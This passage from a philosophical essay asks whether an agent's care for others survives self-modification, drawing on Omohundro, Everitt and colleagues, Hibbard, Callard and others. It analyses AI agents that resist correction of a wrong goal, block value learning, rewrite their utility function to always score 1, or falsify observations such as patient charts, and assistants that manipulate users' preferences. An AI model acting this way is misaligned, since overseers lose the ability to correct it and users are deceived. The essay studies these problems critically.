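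Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, the rules that score outcomes by how much a system prefers them. Most actions affect a small part of the future, but a system that changes itself affects everything it does from then on. A chess program that finds a faster way to search for moves has a strong reason to adopt it, because it will play better in every later game. A change of goal lasts just as long. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an arsonist who changes a book-loving agent into one that wants to burn books, so that it works against everything it used to want.

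A goal-directed agent can have reason to resist even a mild change to its goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines someone trying to make a chess robot value checkers as well. The robot would resist because the change would lead it to play less chess. The argument assumes only that the robot wants to play chess and can predict what its successor will do, not that it is attached to its goal or afraid of change.

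Omohundro allows some exceptions. Several are strategic, like the AI that shares its concern with its programmers so that they won't turn it off. In another, an agent whose utility function takes up a lot of memory might delete the parts it expects never to use. Omohundro thinks this is unlikely to come up, but the agent would be giving up some of its goal without pressure from anyone.

### An agent that can rewrite itself

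Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put Omohundro's argument into mathematics and found conditions under which it fails. Their agent acts in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives a *percept*, which is whatever it observes in return. All the actions and percepts so far make up the *history*. The agent has beliefs about how likely each percept is, a *policy* that picks an action after any history, and a utility function u that gives each history a score between 0 and 1. It tries to get the highest expected total of

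u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + …

Here h₁ is the history after the first step, h₂ the history after the second, and so on. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. If γ is 0.9, a score at the next step counts nine-tenths as much as the same score now.

Everitt and colleagues then give every action a second part, which sets the agent's policy or its utility function for the next step. Changing the policy alters how the agent chooses but not its goal, rather like edit B. Changing the utility function alters the goal, like edit C, and affects behaviour indirectly, because the successor does whatever is best by the new goal. The agent can make practically any change at any step. No real system has that much power over itself, but if an agent with unlimited opportunities to ruin itself would not do so, one with fewer opportunities should be safe too.

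What the agent does with this power depends on how it scores the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents.

| Agent | What it maximises at the first step |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E_now[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …] |
| Ignorant | E_now[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …] |
| Realistic | E_real[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …] |

E is an expected value, u₁ is the agent's present utility function, and u₂, u₃, … are its later ones. E_now is calculated as if the agent's present policy will keep choosing its acts. E_real is calculated using whichever policy the agent will have at each point. The hedonistic agent scores each stretch of the future by the goal it will have then, while the other two use their present goal. Only the realistic agent takes into account that it will act differently if it changes.

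### Three chess players

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a program plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each step is one game, a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The program expects to win 80 per cent of its games. If it changes nothing, its expected total is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 + … = 8.

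The hedonistic program scores the future by the function it will have after the command. That gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, so it sends the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is the best a hedonistic agent can do, since no plan can score above 1/(1 − γ). Afterwards the program has no reason to win at chess. It may not mind being shut down, or it may care only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes a similar case, in which a reward-seeking agent whose program the world can rewrite comes to resemble an agent whose only purpose is survival. A hedonistic doctor would gladly take a pill that made her content however her patients fared.

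Now suppose that the ignorant program could replace its way of choosing moves with one that plays the first legal move it finds. It predicts its later games as if it would still be choosing moves in the old way, so it expects a total of 8 whether or not it makes the replacement. Everitt and colleagues prove the general version. If π and π̃ are two policies that treat the world identically but install different successors, then

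V(π̃) = V(π)

where V is the value the ignorant agent gives a policy. It has no preference between them and could wreck itself by accident. The program's real total after the replacement would be about 0.8, from the current game, because it would lose nearly all the others. A doctor who takes stimulants to get through long shifts, and never wonders what sort of doctor they will turn her into, makes the same mistake.

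The realistic program predicts that, once it sends the command, it will be as satisfied with losing as with winning. If it then plays carelessly and loses every game, its total by its present goal is again 0.8, so it does not exploit the bug. It would accept a better search method that raised its winning rate to 90 per cent from the next game on, because its total would then be 0.8 + 8.1, or 8.9.

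The main theorem about realistic agents is that, at every step t and after any percepts,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Q₁ measures how good an act is by the agent's original utility function, including the act's effects on later behaviour. π₁ is the original policy, and πₜ is the agent's policy at step t. So however often the agent has rewritten itself, its acts are still as good by its original goal as the ones its original policy would have chosen.

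The proof goes one step at a time. A successor that would choose badly after some percept would lower the expected total, so an agent that chooses optimally would not turn itself into that successor. Any successor it accepts is therefore also optimal by the original goal, and faces the same decision at the next step. This holds even for rare percepts, because the agent gives every possible percept some probability.

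Everitt and colleagues call it nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well, since these agents maximise what the researchers measure. Comparing them with the other agents is more informative, because it shows that Omohundro's argument works for an agent that both foresees how a change will affect its behaviour and judges the results by its present goal. A clever agent that fails to do either may abandon its goal.

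### Hibbard's version

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) had already proved a related result for an agent that also chooses an action and a successor together. He assumes that nothing in the environment can read or rewrite the agent's program, that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, and that it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Such an agent never changes its policy, because a strictly better policy would have to do better after at least one observation, and the original policy already picks the best action and successor after every observation.

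Hibbard's agent keeps its current policy when another is equally good, which is sensible because changing for no benefit wastes effort. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break such ties in any way. They show that *every* optimal policy for a realistic agent makes only "essentially harmless" changes, whereas Hibbard shows that at least one optimal policy makes none. Everitt and colleagues point out that an ignorant agent also has an optimal policy that makes no changes, but it may follow a different one.

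An agent can also cheat without changing its goal. The chess program's goal is to receive rewards, so even the realistic version might tamper with the chessboard software so that it always reported a win. Hibbard's main proposal addresses this problem, and he explains it with his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is satisfied that they are reasonably happy. He judges how they are from his picture of the world, and because he wants them to be well, he has a reason to keep that picture accurate. He suggests giving AI systems goals of this kind, and works through two simple cases in which such an agent chooses not to interfere with its own view of the world. An agent that cared about patients would need this kind of goal, because an agent that only wanted to read good news on their charts could falsify the charts.

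### What a realistic doctor would sign

Suppose the doctor were a realistic agent whose only goal was her patients' good, with everyone counting equally. She would accept edit A if steadier hands helped them more than her distress did, and edit B if the triage scores saved more of them than her judgement. Suppose also that frightened patients gained 100 units of good a year from knowing that she always kept her word. She would accept edit D if keeping one promise a year deprived somebody in the next room of 60 units, but not if it deprived them of 150.

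She would refuse edit C as it stands, because whenever it changed her choice of patient, the new choice would be no better by her present weights, and usually worse. But she would accept it if the clinic in return offered the hospital a scanner that would save more people than would be lost through her reduced concern for strangers. Omohundro mentions a similar bargain, in which a very poor system takes money to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products.

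So this doctor has no special test for changes to her goal. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about their realistic agent. A new utility function matters to that agent only through the acts it will lead to, so changing its goal is just another way to change its policy.

### The same acts for a different goal

The theorem about realistic agents guarantees acts that are good by the standard of the original goal, but not that the successor has that goal. Everitt and colleagues describe a way to get such acts without the goal. For any policy π, they define a utility function that equals 1 when the agent's latest act is the one π would have chosen and 0 otherwise. An agent with this function will do exactly what π says. They use this to show that any change of policy can also be made by changing the utility function, but the construction also has an odd consequence for care.

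A nursing robot whose goal is its patients' good could replace that goal with the goal of following π, where π is the best policy for its patients' good. It would still fetch water, call for help and sit up with the dying. The patients would do equally well, so a realistic robot would not object to the change. But it would then want only to follow π, and would no longer want its patients to recover. On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, it would no longer care about them, because its desire would have a different object.

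Hibbard's rule about ties would prevent the swap only while swapping and not swapping remained tied. If looking up the right act were quicker than working out what a patient needed, and the robot could use the time it saved on the ward, it would *prefer* the swap for its patients' sake. This can't happen in the formal models, where calculation takes no time, but real systems have limited time and memory. A real list of acts would also contain mistakes, and the changed robot would have no reason of its own to look for them.

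Everitt and colleagues also point out that their guarantee covers only the acts the agent actually chooses, so a successor might behave badly in situations that its own choices should never lead to. Suppose the nursing robot would never deliberately give a patient the wrong drug. It could accept a new utility function identical to the old one, except that once the robot had deliberately given a patient the wrong drug, that patient's welfare would score 0 whatever happened to them. The changed robot would still avoid doing this, because 0 is the worst possible score. But if a fault ever made it do so, it would have no reason to save the patient.

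An agent that can't look far ahead could lose more. In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a commenter imagines an AI that plans two steps at a time and wants to make paperclips without killing anyone. Its best plan is to fetch materials and then make paperclips. While it fetches them, it could drop the part of its goal about not killing. As long as killing someone wouldn't produce more paperclips at the next step, it will do the same thing either way, so the change makes its plan no worse by its original goal.

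Omohundro's point about storage shows that an agent might accept such a loss even when it can see the danger. Suppose a robot on an adult ward cares equally about anyone it might ever treat. If it deleted its concern for children, it could store better dosing tables and do its adult patients 1 extra unit of good over the year. But if children were moved to the ward, they would lose 50 units of good because of the deletion. If the chance of that is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 0.5 units, which is less than the gain, so the robot deletes its concern for children. It would keep that concern if the chance were above 2 per cent.

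On Frankfurt's account, someone who cares wants to go on caring, and could object to the nursing robot's swap even if no patient would ever notice a difference. The models also can't represent that objection, because Everitt and colleagues define utility functions that score only what the agent does in the world and what it observes, not the changes it makes to itself. They had good reasons to leave those changes out, since some are useful and the aim was to show that designers needn't penalise self-modification to make an agent safe.

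### Perfect foresight and a goal in one place

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly how each of its actions will change it, and say that relaxing this assumption is an important next step. The doctor doesn't know exactly how edit A would change her, because she doesn't know whether "distress" includes sorrow. If she guesses wrong, she could approve an edit she would have refused had she understood it.

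Even with perfect foresight, a realistic agent might reject changes that we would want it to accept. Everitt and colleagues warn that if its designers gave it the wrong goal, it would resist correction. If the designers meant its utility function to change as it learned what people value, it would want to stop the learning, because it would judge the later functions by its present one and see them as mistakes. Suppose a robot's goal is to keep an old man safe, and its designers expect it to learn that he would rather go out for walks. The robot could foresee that after learning this it would let him take more risks, so it would have a reason not to learn it. A robot whose goal from the start was to give him the life he wanted wouldn't have this problem, because learning about the walks would help it pursue that goal.

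The models also assume that the goal is written down in one place, separate from everything that serves it. Omohundro expects advanced systems to arrange this for themselves, even if their designers left the goal implicit in an algorithm, because a system that expects to rewrite itself repeatedly has a reason to state clearly what the rewrites should preserve. That may be right about a very capable AI, but the doctor has no such statement in her head. If the clinic took away all her sorrow at her patients' pain, this would most naturally count in the model as a change of policy that left her goal alone, but on Helm's account it would remove part of her care.

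### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

All of this depends on an agent judging changes by its current goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to protect that goal. They criticise part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* describes as the view that a wide range of ends have common means, including preserving one's own desires.

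The thesis concerns only instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* entry (2013) defines as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan and colleagues call this means-rationality and distinguish it from ends-rationality, or choosing one's ends for good reasons. They argue that an agent can drop a goal without failing to take the means to any goal it currently has.

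In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She never fails at the goal, because nobody offers her cake on Monday and she no longer has the goal on Tuesday.

The obvious reply is that she went wrong on Monday, when she made the decision. A critic in the LessWrong discussion adapts another of their cases to make this point. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. When she decides not to press it, she still wants a blue wall but is refusing a step she needs to get one.

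Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will lack the means you need later. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time the wall is left unfinished, finishing it is no longer Marian's goal. The critic answers that Marian is irrational because she fails to take the necessary means while she still has the goal.

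Much of the dispute is about what it is to have a goal. Another commenter distinguishes an agent that maximises the expected value of

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

from one that maximises the expected value of

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are future states of the world and each V is the agent's way of valuing them at a particular time, with V₀ as the present one. An agent of the first kind judges the whole future by its present values and has a reason to protect them, as the realistic agent does. One of the second kind would like to switch at once to values that are very easy to satisfy, like the hedonistic agent.

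Southan replies that the argument concerns neither kind. Dropping a goal doesn't have to satisfy anything, as long as it doesn't make the agent fail at a goal it still has. An agent could even decide, while it still has a goal, that failing at it won't matter once the goal is gone. If Ronya wants to refuse cake as few times as possible, she should keep her goal, because keeping it leads to no refusals and dropping it leads to one. If she only wants never to refuse cake *while she has the goal*, neither choice leads to a refusal that violates it.

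Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that AI systems may well have goals about the whole future. Southan claims only that means-rationality alone doesn't require every possible agent to keep its goals. That seems right, because an agent could have goals of Ronya's second kind. But Omohundro's argument still holds for agents whose goals are about the whole future.

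Concern for others seems to be that sort of goal. A parent who makes a will to provide for young children decades into the future will be dead, and so have no goals, by the time the plan succeeds or fails. It would still be irrational for a parent who wanted the children to prosper to tear up the will. Southan and colleagues could say that a will is an ordinary means and that their exception covers only the goal itself. But they make the exception because the failure comes when the agent no longer has the goal, which is also true of the parent.

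Ronya's wish for cake is more like the wish to flick away a crumb, which nobody would mind losing, than like a parent's concern for their children. A parent who learned that they would stop caring about their children the next day would use the remaining time to find someone else to look after them.

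## Is approval by the earlier self the right test?

A parent who would spend their last caring day finding someone to look after the children would presumably refuse an edit that made the search necessary. This suggests a way to tell harmless edits from harmful ones, which is to ask the person beforehand. Put exactly, the test is this:

An edit leaves an agent's concern for others intact if and only if the earlier self, judging by its own values, would approve of it after hearing what the edit would do.

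The test combines two claims, and someone could accept either without the other. The first is that the earlier self's approval is sufficient for an edit to leave their care intact, which implies that nobody would ever approve an edit that ended their care. The second is that approval is necessary, which implies that any edit a person would refuse must end or damage their care.

### Gandhi's pill

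In the usual example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him willing to kill. *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, a blog post by erratio (2010), describes the pill as making murder seem acceptable to him while leaving his other values alone. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want his future self to do things his present self isn't comfortable with.

There are good reasons to trust Gandhi's refusal of the pill. He has the concern that is at risk, and he can see that people would die if he lost it. We would learn much less by asking him afterwards, because the pill, if it worked, would itself have made him see nothing wrong with taking it.

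Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, gives an example of this problem. Dracula offers to make you a vampire, and you have a few moments to decide. His minions are charming and think the choice is easy. A friend who once found the idea of drinking blood disgusting is now a vampire and is sure you would be very happy as one. But vampires have a reputation for manipulating people, and Dracula's bite may have distorted what vampires want. You haven't been bitten, so your judgement is at least free of that influence.

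Gandhi doesn't need a theory of care to give his answer, either. Helm, Frankfurt, and Arpaly and Schroeder would disagree about what the pill takes away, but he only has to know that it would make him start killing people. If the test worked, it would let us avoid the dispute about what care consists of.

### Choosing without knowing enough

Paul's main point about the vampire is that you can't know what it is like to be one until you are one. She calls an experience transformative if it both teaches you something you could learn only by having it and changes what you care about. Her main real-life example is having a first child. She argues that people facing such a choice don't know the future self they are choosing to become, so someone could approve a change in good faith and become someone they would never have agreed to be.

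Other philosophers think we can know more than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Harman argues that people who have looked after a much younger sibling have some evidence about parenthood. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe. They argue that it is therefore reasonable to look. Paul replies that people who choose this way aren't basing their choice on what the experience will be like.

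The doctor could accept that reply, because she mainly wants to know whether she would still get up at night for a patient, not what edit A would feel like. Colleagues of doctors who have had the edit could tell her whether those doctors still do. But she has to compare herself with doctors who are like her in the relevant ways. In Moss's example from the same encyclopedia entry, half of all women find childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, so a woman who plans to decline one can't rely on the figure for all women.

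Suppose 100 doctors have had edit A, and 90 of them answer night calls as reliably as before. Ten of the 100 used to depend on distress to get them out of bed, and only two of those ten still answer reliably. If our doctor is like those ten and doesn't know it, she will expect a 90 per cent chance of staying reliable when her real chance is nearer 20 per cent. She could then approve an edit she would have refused if she had known herself better.

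### Approving the loss of care

A doctor may agree to the treatment that would make her a better surgeon but leave her interested only in her salary, even if she knows exactly what she will lose. Gandhi could face a similar choice in one of erratio's cases, where he is the only person who can kill a researcher who is about to complete a disastrous AI. Erratio asks whether it would be ethical to force him to take a pill that removes his reluctance to kill, so that he saves everyone. He could take it willingly if he cares most about people living, but he would refuse if he cares most about never killing anyone himself. The pill would have the same effect in both cases, so whether he approves of it doesn't tell us what it would do to him.

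A commenter on the post suggests a trade in which both sides approve of giving up their own goals. Alex has a talent for painting but wants the world to have more good music, while Beth has a talent for composing but wants more good paintings. They would gladly swap goals, because Alex would then paint, Beth would compose, and the world would have more of what each originally wanted.

Two aid workers could agree to swap concerns if each cared about people whom only the other knew how to help. Everyone they had cared about would be better off, but neither worker would still care about the people she started with. Both would have approved the swap with full knowledge and for generous reasons, so the earlier self's approval isn't enough to show that her concern has stayed intact.

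### Approval from a self that someone has already changed

Suppose the clinic spends a year secretly giving the doctor a drug that makes strangers' pain seem less important to her. It then offers her edit C, which would halve the weight she gives to strangers. This now seems to her like a small correction, so she signs. She understands the edit and approves of it by her current values, but the clinic gave her some of those values. The test can't detect this because it relies on the approval of her self just before edit C, which the clinic had already changed.

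*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a similar problem, in which an AI assistant influences a woman called Alice until she can eat unhealthily without guilt. "Final Alice" endorses the change, but "initial Alice" might have found it horrifying and called it manipulation. The paper argues that common ways of training AI systems can reward them for influencing people's preferences. An assistant that had already changed Alice's preferences could ask her permission for the next change and would probably get it.

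Asking the doctor as she was before the clinic interfered would exclude the drug's influence, but not that of her parents, her teachers and her first bad night in the emergency room, which all helped to form her values. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, points out that if an earlier self has authority over a later one just because it came first, a still earlier self must have authority over both. If we keep going back, we end up consulting a small child. So we need a way to tell influences that corrupt a person's judgement from those that educate it, and knowing which came first isn't enough.

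### A hundred pills

Approval can go wrong even when everyone is honest and well informed. Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could save lives with the money, so he accepts. He might take five such pills if he is sure he would keep to his ideals at 95 per cent of his original reluctance. But when he decides whether to take a sixth, he is already at 95 per cent and cares slightly less about staying peaceful.

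We can score his reluctance out of 100 and suppose that each Gandhi will accept a successor up to 5 points more murderous than himself, but no more. Then the stages go

100 → 95 → 90 → … → 5 → 0

After twenty stages and a hundred pills, Gandhi has a hundred million dollars and no reluctance to kill. The Gandhi who began each stage approved it. But the original Gandhi would have rejected any later self whose reluctance was below 95, and he had no say after the first stage.

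The result is nearly as bad if each Gandhi gives up 5 per cent of his remaining reluctance. His score after n stages is 100 × 0.95ⁿ, which never reaches zero but falls below 50 after fourteen stages and below 1 after ninety.

A Gandhi with enough foresight would see this coming and refuse the first pill. Like the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' models, he would judge the choice by everything it was likely to lead to. Alexander thinks this refusal would also be odd, because Gandhi would be turning down a million dollars to avoid becoming someone almost indistinguishable from himself.

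Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a fixed limit before he takes any pills. He could swear an oath to take only five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander uses the same method when he plays computer games late at night. At midnight he wants ten more minutes, and at ten past he wants ten more. It helps if he decides early in the evening to stop at midnight, because midnight is a more natural place to stop than ten past.

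A score of 95 isn't a natural place to stop, which makes Gandhi's limit harder to keep. As Alexander says, Gandhi at 95 would like to commit to stopping at 90 instead. An oath will restrain him only if he still takes oaths seriously, and the threat to destroy his possessions will work only if they are worth more to him than the money he is offered. If he values them at three million dollars, he will take five more pills for five million and let his friend destroy the possessions, after which his friend has nothing left to threaten.

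Small steps can also be a sensible way to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a couple who have coffee, then dinner, and after several decades find that love has changed them in ways they could never have imagined. Ullmann-Margalit recommends small steps for big decisions, such as living together before marrying, because they make the break with one's old life less sharp and leave a way back. A couple who live together first also learn about each other, and can use what they learn to decide whether to marry. Gandhi's pills only make him less able to see why he should stop, without teaching him anything about murder.

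A chain of changes that starts with a wish to care more can still end badly. Stuart Armstrong worries about this in his 2013 post *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death*. He would like to value other people more. His more altruistic successor would want to be perfectly altruistic towards humans and to care more about animals, and the next would ask why humans should matter more than animals. One commenter warns against making the universe altruistic towards rocks just because altruism sounds good. Another says that only the last step is plainly wrong, because the others have reasons behind them.

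Each of these selves approves of the next, and none wants to care less about anybody. But Armstrong's time and money are limited. If he shares them equally among more and more creatures, he could end up with almost nothing for the people he first wanted to help.

### Growth that the earlier self would have refused

The earlier self's approval isn't necessary for care to survive a change, because people sometimes refuse changes for reasons that have nothing to do with care. The post about Gandhi also describes Charlie, who is so depressed that he is certain life is meaningless and will never improve. A pill would cure him without side effects, but he refuses it because he doesn't want his future self to believe that everything is fine when, as he sees it, it isn't.

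Suppose Charlie has a daughter whom he loves but can rarely bring himself to play with. The cure would not change his love for her, but it would make that love easier to show. He refuses the cure because he wants to avoid a delusion, not because he would care about her less. A commenter suggests that he might change his mind if he also cares about his family, who suffer because of his depression.

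People can also refuse to care about *more* people. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their book about the dangers of advanced AI, Yudkowsky and Soares note that people have gone from seeing no reason to care about slavery, because it didn't affect them or their group, to deciding that it mattered. Most slaveholders would have refused an edit that produced this change. A slaveholder who came to care about the people he enslaved would still have loved his children, but he would have had to free those people, which could have left his children poorer. His refusal would show only that he didn't want to make the sacrifices that caring about anyone else would require.

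Becoming a parent can change people in ways they would once have refused. Callard mentions people who fiercely value their independence and become wonderful parents. As *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) points out, many parents also come to prefer having had their particular child. A person's earlier and later selves can even disagree about which preferences are good to have.

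Callard thinks approval can't give anyone new values. Suppose a woman has three values and wonders whether one of them, her love of beauty, is worth having. If she judges it by all three, she has already assumed that it is. If she sets it aside and asks whether someone with only the other two ought to love beauty, she learns only about that imaginary person. She could instead ask whether some new value would fit with those she has, but she could conclude at most that she ought to have it, which isn't the same as having it.

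Callard draws on the philosopher Galen Strawson to turn this into a dilemma. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If they don't, they seem to come from luck or outside influence, and she hasn't changed *herself*.

Callard's solution is aspiration. A woman who wants to appreciate classical music senses that there is something good in it but can't yet say what. She goes to concerts, takes classes, relies on people who already love music, and gradually needs them less. She measures her progress against the listener she hopes to become. So the earlier self, as Callard puts it, is "not the lender but the borrower of normative authority". Martin, the executive who resolves to care about what interests his children, seems to be in this position. He can't yet see what is good about his daughter's football matches, but he hopes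 to.

Callard compares a person to a boat whose sailors rebuild it at sea. They can never step off it, but they can change its shape, so a rowboat could gradually become a warship or even an aeroplane. This is encouraging for Martin, but Gandhi also rebuilt himself from within, one pill at a time. Callard's music lover can look back and say, "This was what I was after all along", but your vampire friend could say the same.

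The difference seems to be that an aspirant has to work at understanding the value they hope to acquire, while taking a pill requires no such understanding. This helps explain how a change can be a person's own achievement even though their earlier self couldn't fully approve of it. But this work doesn't guarantee that the change is good, since a person can also work at learning to be cruel.

In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, Ben Wolfson objects that the aspirants in Callard's theory have no actual desire to do what they are doing, only an intellectual respect for it. If an ordinary interest in music can explain why a student takes lessons, the student's earlier self may be able to approve of them after all. But this wouldn't fix the test in the slaveholder's case, because he might have had no interest in the lives of the people he enslaved.

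### Fixed values or open ones

If we forbid every change that the earlier self would refuse, we rule out some moral growth, but if we allow such changes, we may not be able to predict what the person will become. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, calls this the value drift dilemma and describes it for a hypothetical AI that learns continually, as a human brain does. If its designers lock in some of its present values, such as the view that torture is bad, they prevent it from growing morally, and it may cope badly when technology and its understanding of the world change radically. If they don't, they can't work out what it will want later.

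Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but points out that humanity faces the same dilemma about its own future. If he had to choose, he would mostly leave the AI's values open to change and trust it to use foresight to protect the ones it thought important.

He tests this idea in a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist worries that an AI could gradually change society's norms without meaning to. The optimist thinks the AI would notice the pattern and object. The pessimist answers that human culture has drifted with hardly any forethought. The optimist replies that nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single powerful AI could plan ahead.

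That is a good answer to the worry that nobody would notice. But a Gandhi whose score had fallen to 40 might know exactly how much he had changed and not mind. Foresight can protect a value only while the agent still holds it, so it is most useful before the first pill.

### Three repairs

We could try to repair the test by requiring that the earlier self be fully informed, that both selves approve, or that the first self keep a veto over the whole chain. The table shows how each repair deals with the problems raised so far.

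| Problem | Fully informed earlier self | Approval by both selves | Veto for the first self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken prediction | Solves it | Helps if the later self can report a nasty surprise | Doesn't solve it |
| Approving the loss of care for others' benefit | Doesn't solve it | Doesn't solve it | Doesn't solve it |
| Earlier manipulation | Helps if learning about it restores her judgement | Doesn't solve it | Solves it if the first self came before it |
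| Chain of edits | Doesn't solve it if a new self judges each step | Doesn't solve it if each pair judges only its own step | Solves it |

A fully informed doctor would know whether edit A removes sorrow as well as discomfort. If she learned that the clinic had been drugging her, she might demand an antidote, or she might not care because the drug had worked so well.

It is also unclear what her fully informed self would be like. Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that a person has too many possible ideal versions for us to reach a definite answer about what she should do. The doctor might reach one view about edit C if she spent a year with strangers' families and then studied the hospital's budget, and a different view if she did these things in the opposite order. *On the limits of idealized values* also raises concerns about this kind of indeterminacy, and about circularity. If Paul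 is right that we can learn some things only by experience, the doctor might have to undergo an edit to be fully informed about it, and she would then no longer be the earlier self.

Asking both selves would protect people like Alice. One proposal in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* is to reward an AI for influencing someone only when the influence is unambiguously desirable. A natural way to apply this is to require that initial Alice and final Alice both welcome the influence. But the later self's approval adds little if the edit caused that approval. The doctor might approve of the surgical treatment beforehand for her patients' sake, and afterwards because of her salary. In the chain of pills, each Gandhi is happy to become the next one, and the next one is happy with who he is.

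As a compromise, Pettigrew suggests that a person should choose whatever does best when we add up what their past, present and future selves value, with a weight for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to combining the preferences of different people. Paul objects that Pettigrew's approach treats our future selves like third parties. Gandhi's case raises another problem. If he took the pills at 30 and lived to 80, and every year of his life had equal weight, fifty murderous years could outweigh thirty peaceful ones. We could give the murderous years less weight, but we would need a reason other than our dislike of murder.

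A veto would let the original Gandhi stop the chain at 95, but someone else would have to use it for him because he would no longer be there. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that he will then lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he does, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. If the money doesn't change her too, she could protect his earlier wishes better than an oath would.

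But a veto gives the earlier self power over a later self who may be wiser. The encyclopedia discusses people with dementia whose present wishes conflict with instructions they gave years before. If the illness has made them different people, holding them to those instructions is like binding them to someone else's wishes. A young slaveholder with a veto could stop his older self from coming to care about the people he had enslaved.

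None of the repairs to the approval test helps when a well-informed, unmanipulated person agrees to stop caring because others will benefit. The repaired tests still assess whether the edit is good by someone's values, and a doctor who accepts the surgical treatment may judge that correctly. Whether she will still care afterwards is a separate question. She may know herself well enough to answer it, but her approval doesn't answer it, and someone else with the same facts might predict the outcome just as well.

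### The judge can change too

Yudkowsky and Soares raise a more general doubt about letting a mind judge its own changes. A clever AI that reflected on its flaws, as people sometimes do, would use its present preferences to decide what counted as a flaw. Evolution shaped humans to pass on their genes, but when we think about what we want to be like, most of us would rather love a few children than spend all our time at sperm or egg donor clinics. We don't correct ourselves to suit the process that made us, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI wouldn't either.

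They illustrate this with an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When it reflects on this goal, it sees that having it leads to more giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants, so it approves of the goal. The AI could fix its mistaken beliefs about ovens, because they get in the way of baking, but it has no similar reason to fix its love of cheesecake.

Reflection can also remove something good. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has an impulse toward curiosity but isn't fond of it. The AI might replace its curiosity with calculations of how useful each piece of information would be. They think the beginnings of kindness could disappear in a similar way. An AI that helped people from a simple impulse, and didn't mind losing the impulse, might approve of an edit that removed it.

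What a mind approves of can also depend on small accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares say they know several people who trace their adult outlook to a single thought they had when they were about six. If someone had stopped them from having that thought that day, it might not have come to them later. On this view, the capacity to reflect and approve depends on chance as much as the rest of the mind does, and can change in the same ways.

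The best reply is that a value can be contingent without being any less real or worth protecting. If a doctor cares about strangers only because of a film she saw when she was six, she still cares about them and has a reason to refuse edit C. Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't deny this, since they have the cheesecake AI ask why humans don't break free of loving their families, and they think we should fight to protect what we value.

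This reply works for the doctor because we stipulated that she cares. If we don't know whether an AI cares about people, its approval of a change can't show that it does, since the cheesecake AI would approve of changes just as sincerely. The reply also doesn't help with chains of edits, because each edit may alter how the agent judges the next one. A caring agent could try to protect its way of judging as well as its goals, but it would then have to decide how far to let moral growth change that way of judging.

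### What the doctor's signature tells us

The doctor's signature gives the clinic permission to operate on her. Her permission matters even if the edit would do no harm, because it is her mind. Refusals matter too. In another of erratio's cases, a serial killer is hiding under Gandhi's bed, and even then most people would hesitate to force Gandhi to take the pill. One commenter says people have a right to choose what seems stupid to others. But the doctor's permission has no bearing on whether her care will survive. It also doesn't cover the strangers who would get less of her time after edit C and who haven't been asked.

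If she understands the edit and nobody has manipulated her, her signature also shows that she expects the results to be good by her present values. How far we should trust that expectation depends on how well she knows herself and the edit. For example, her approval of edit B is much better evidence that the triage rule will help her patients if she has studied how it performs than if she has only read the clinic's brochure.

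Her approval is weaker evidence that her care will be preserved. She usually has a reason to keep caring, because her patients would be worse off if she stopped. Suppose the clinic offers her 100 edits, half of which would end her care. She approves 40 of the 50 that would leave it intact and refuses the other 10 because of their side effects. She also approves 5 of the 50 that would end it, because her patients would gain overall. Her care would survive 40 of the 45 edits she approves, or about 89 per cent, so her approval would be quite informative.

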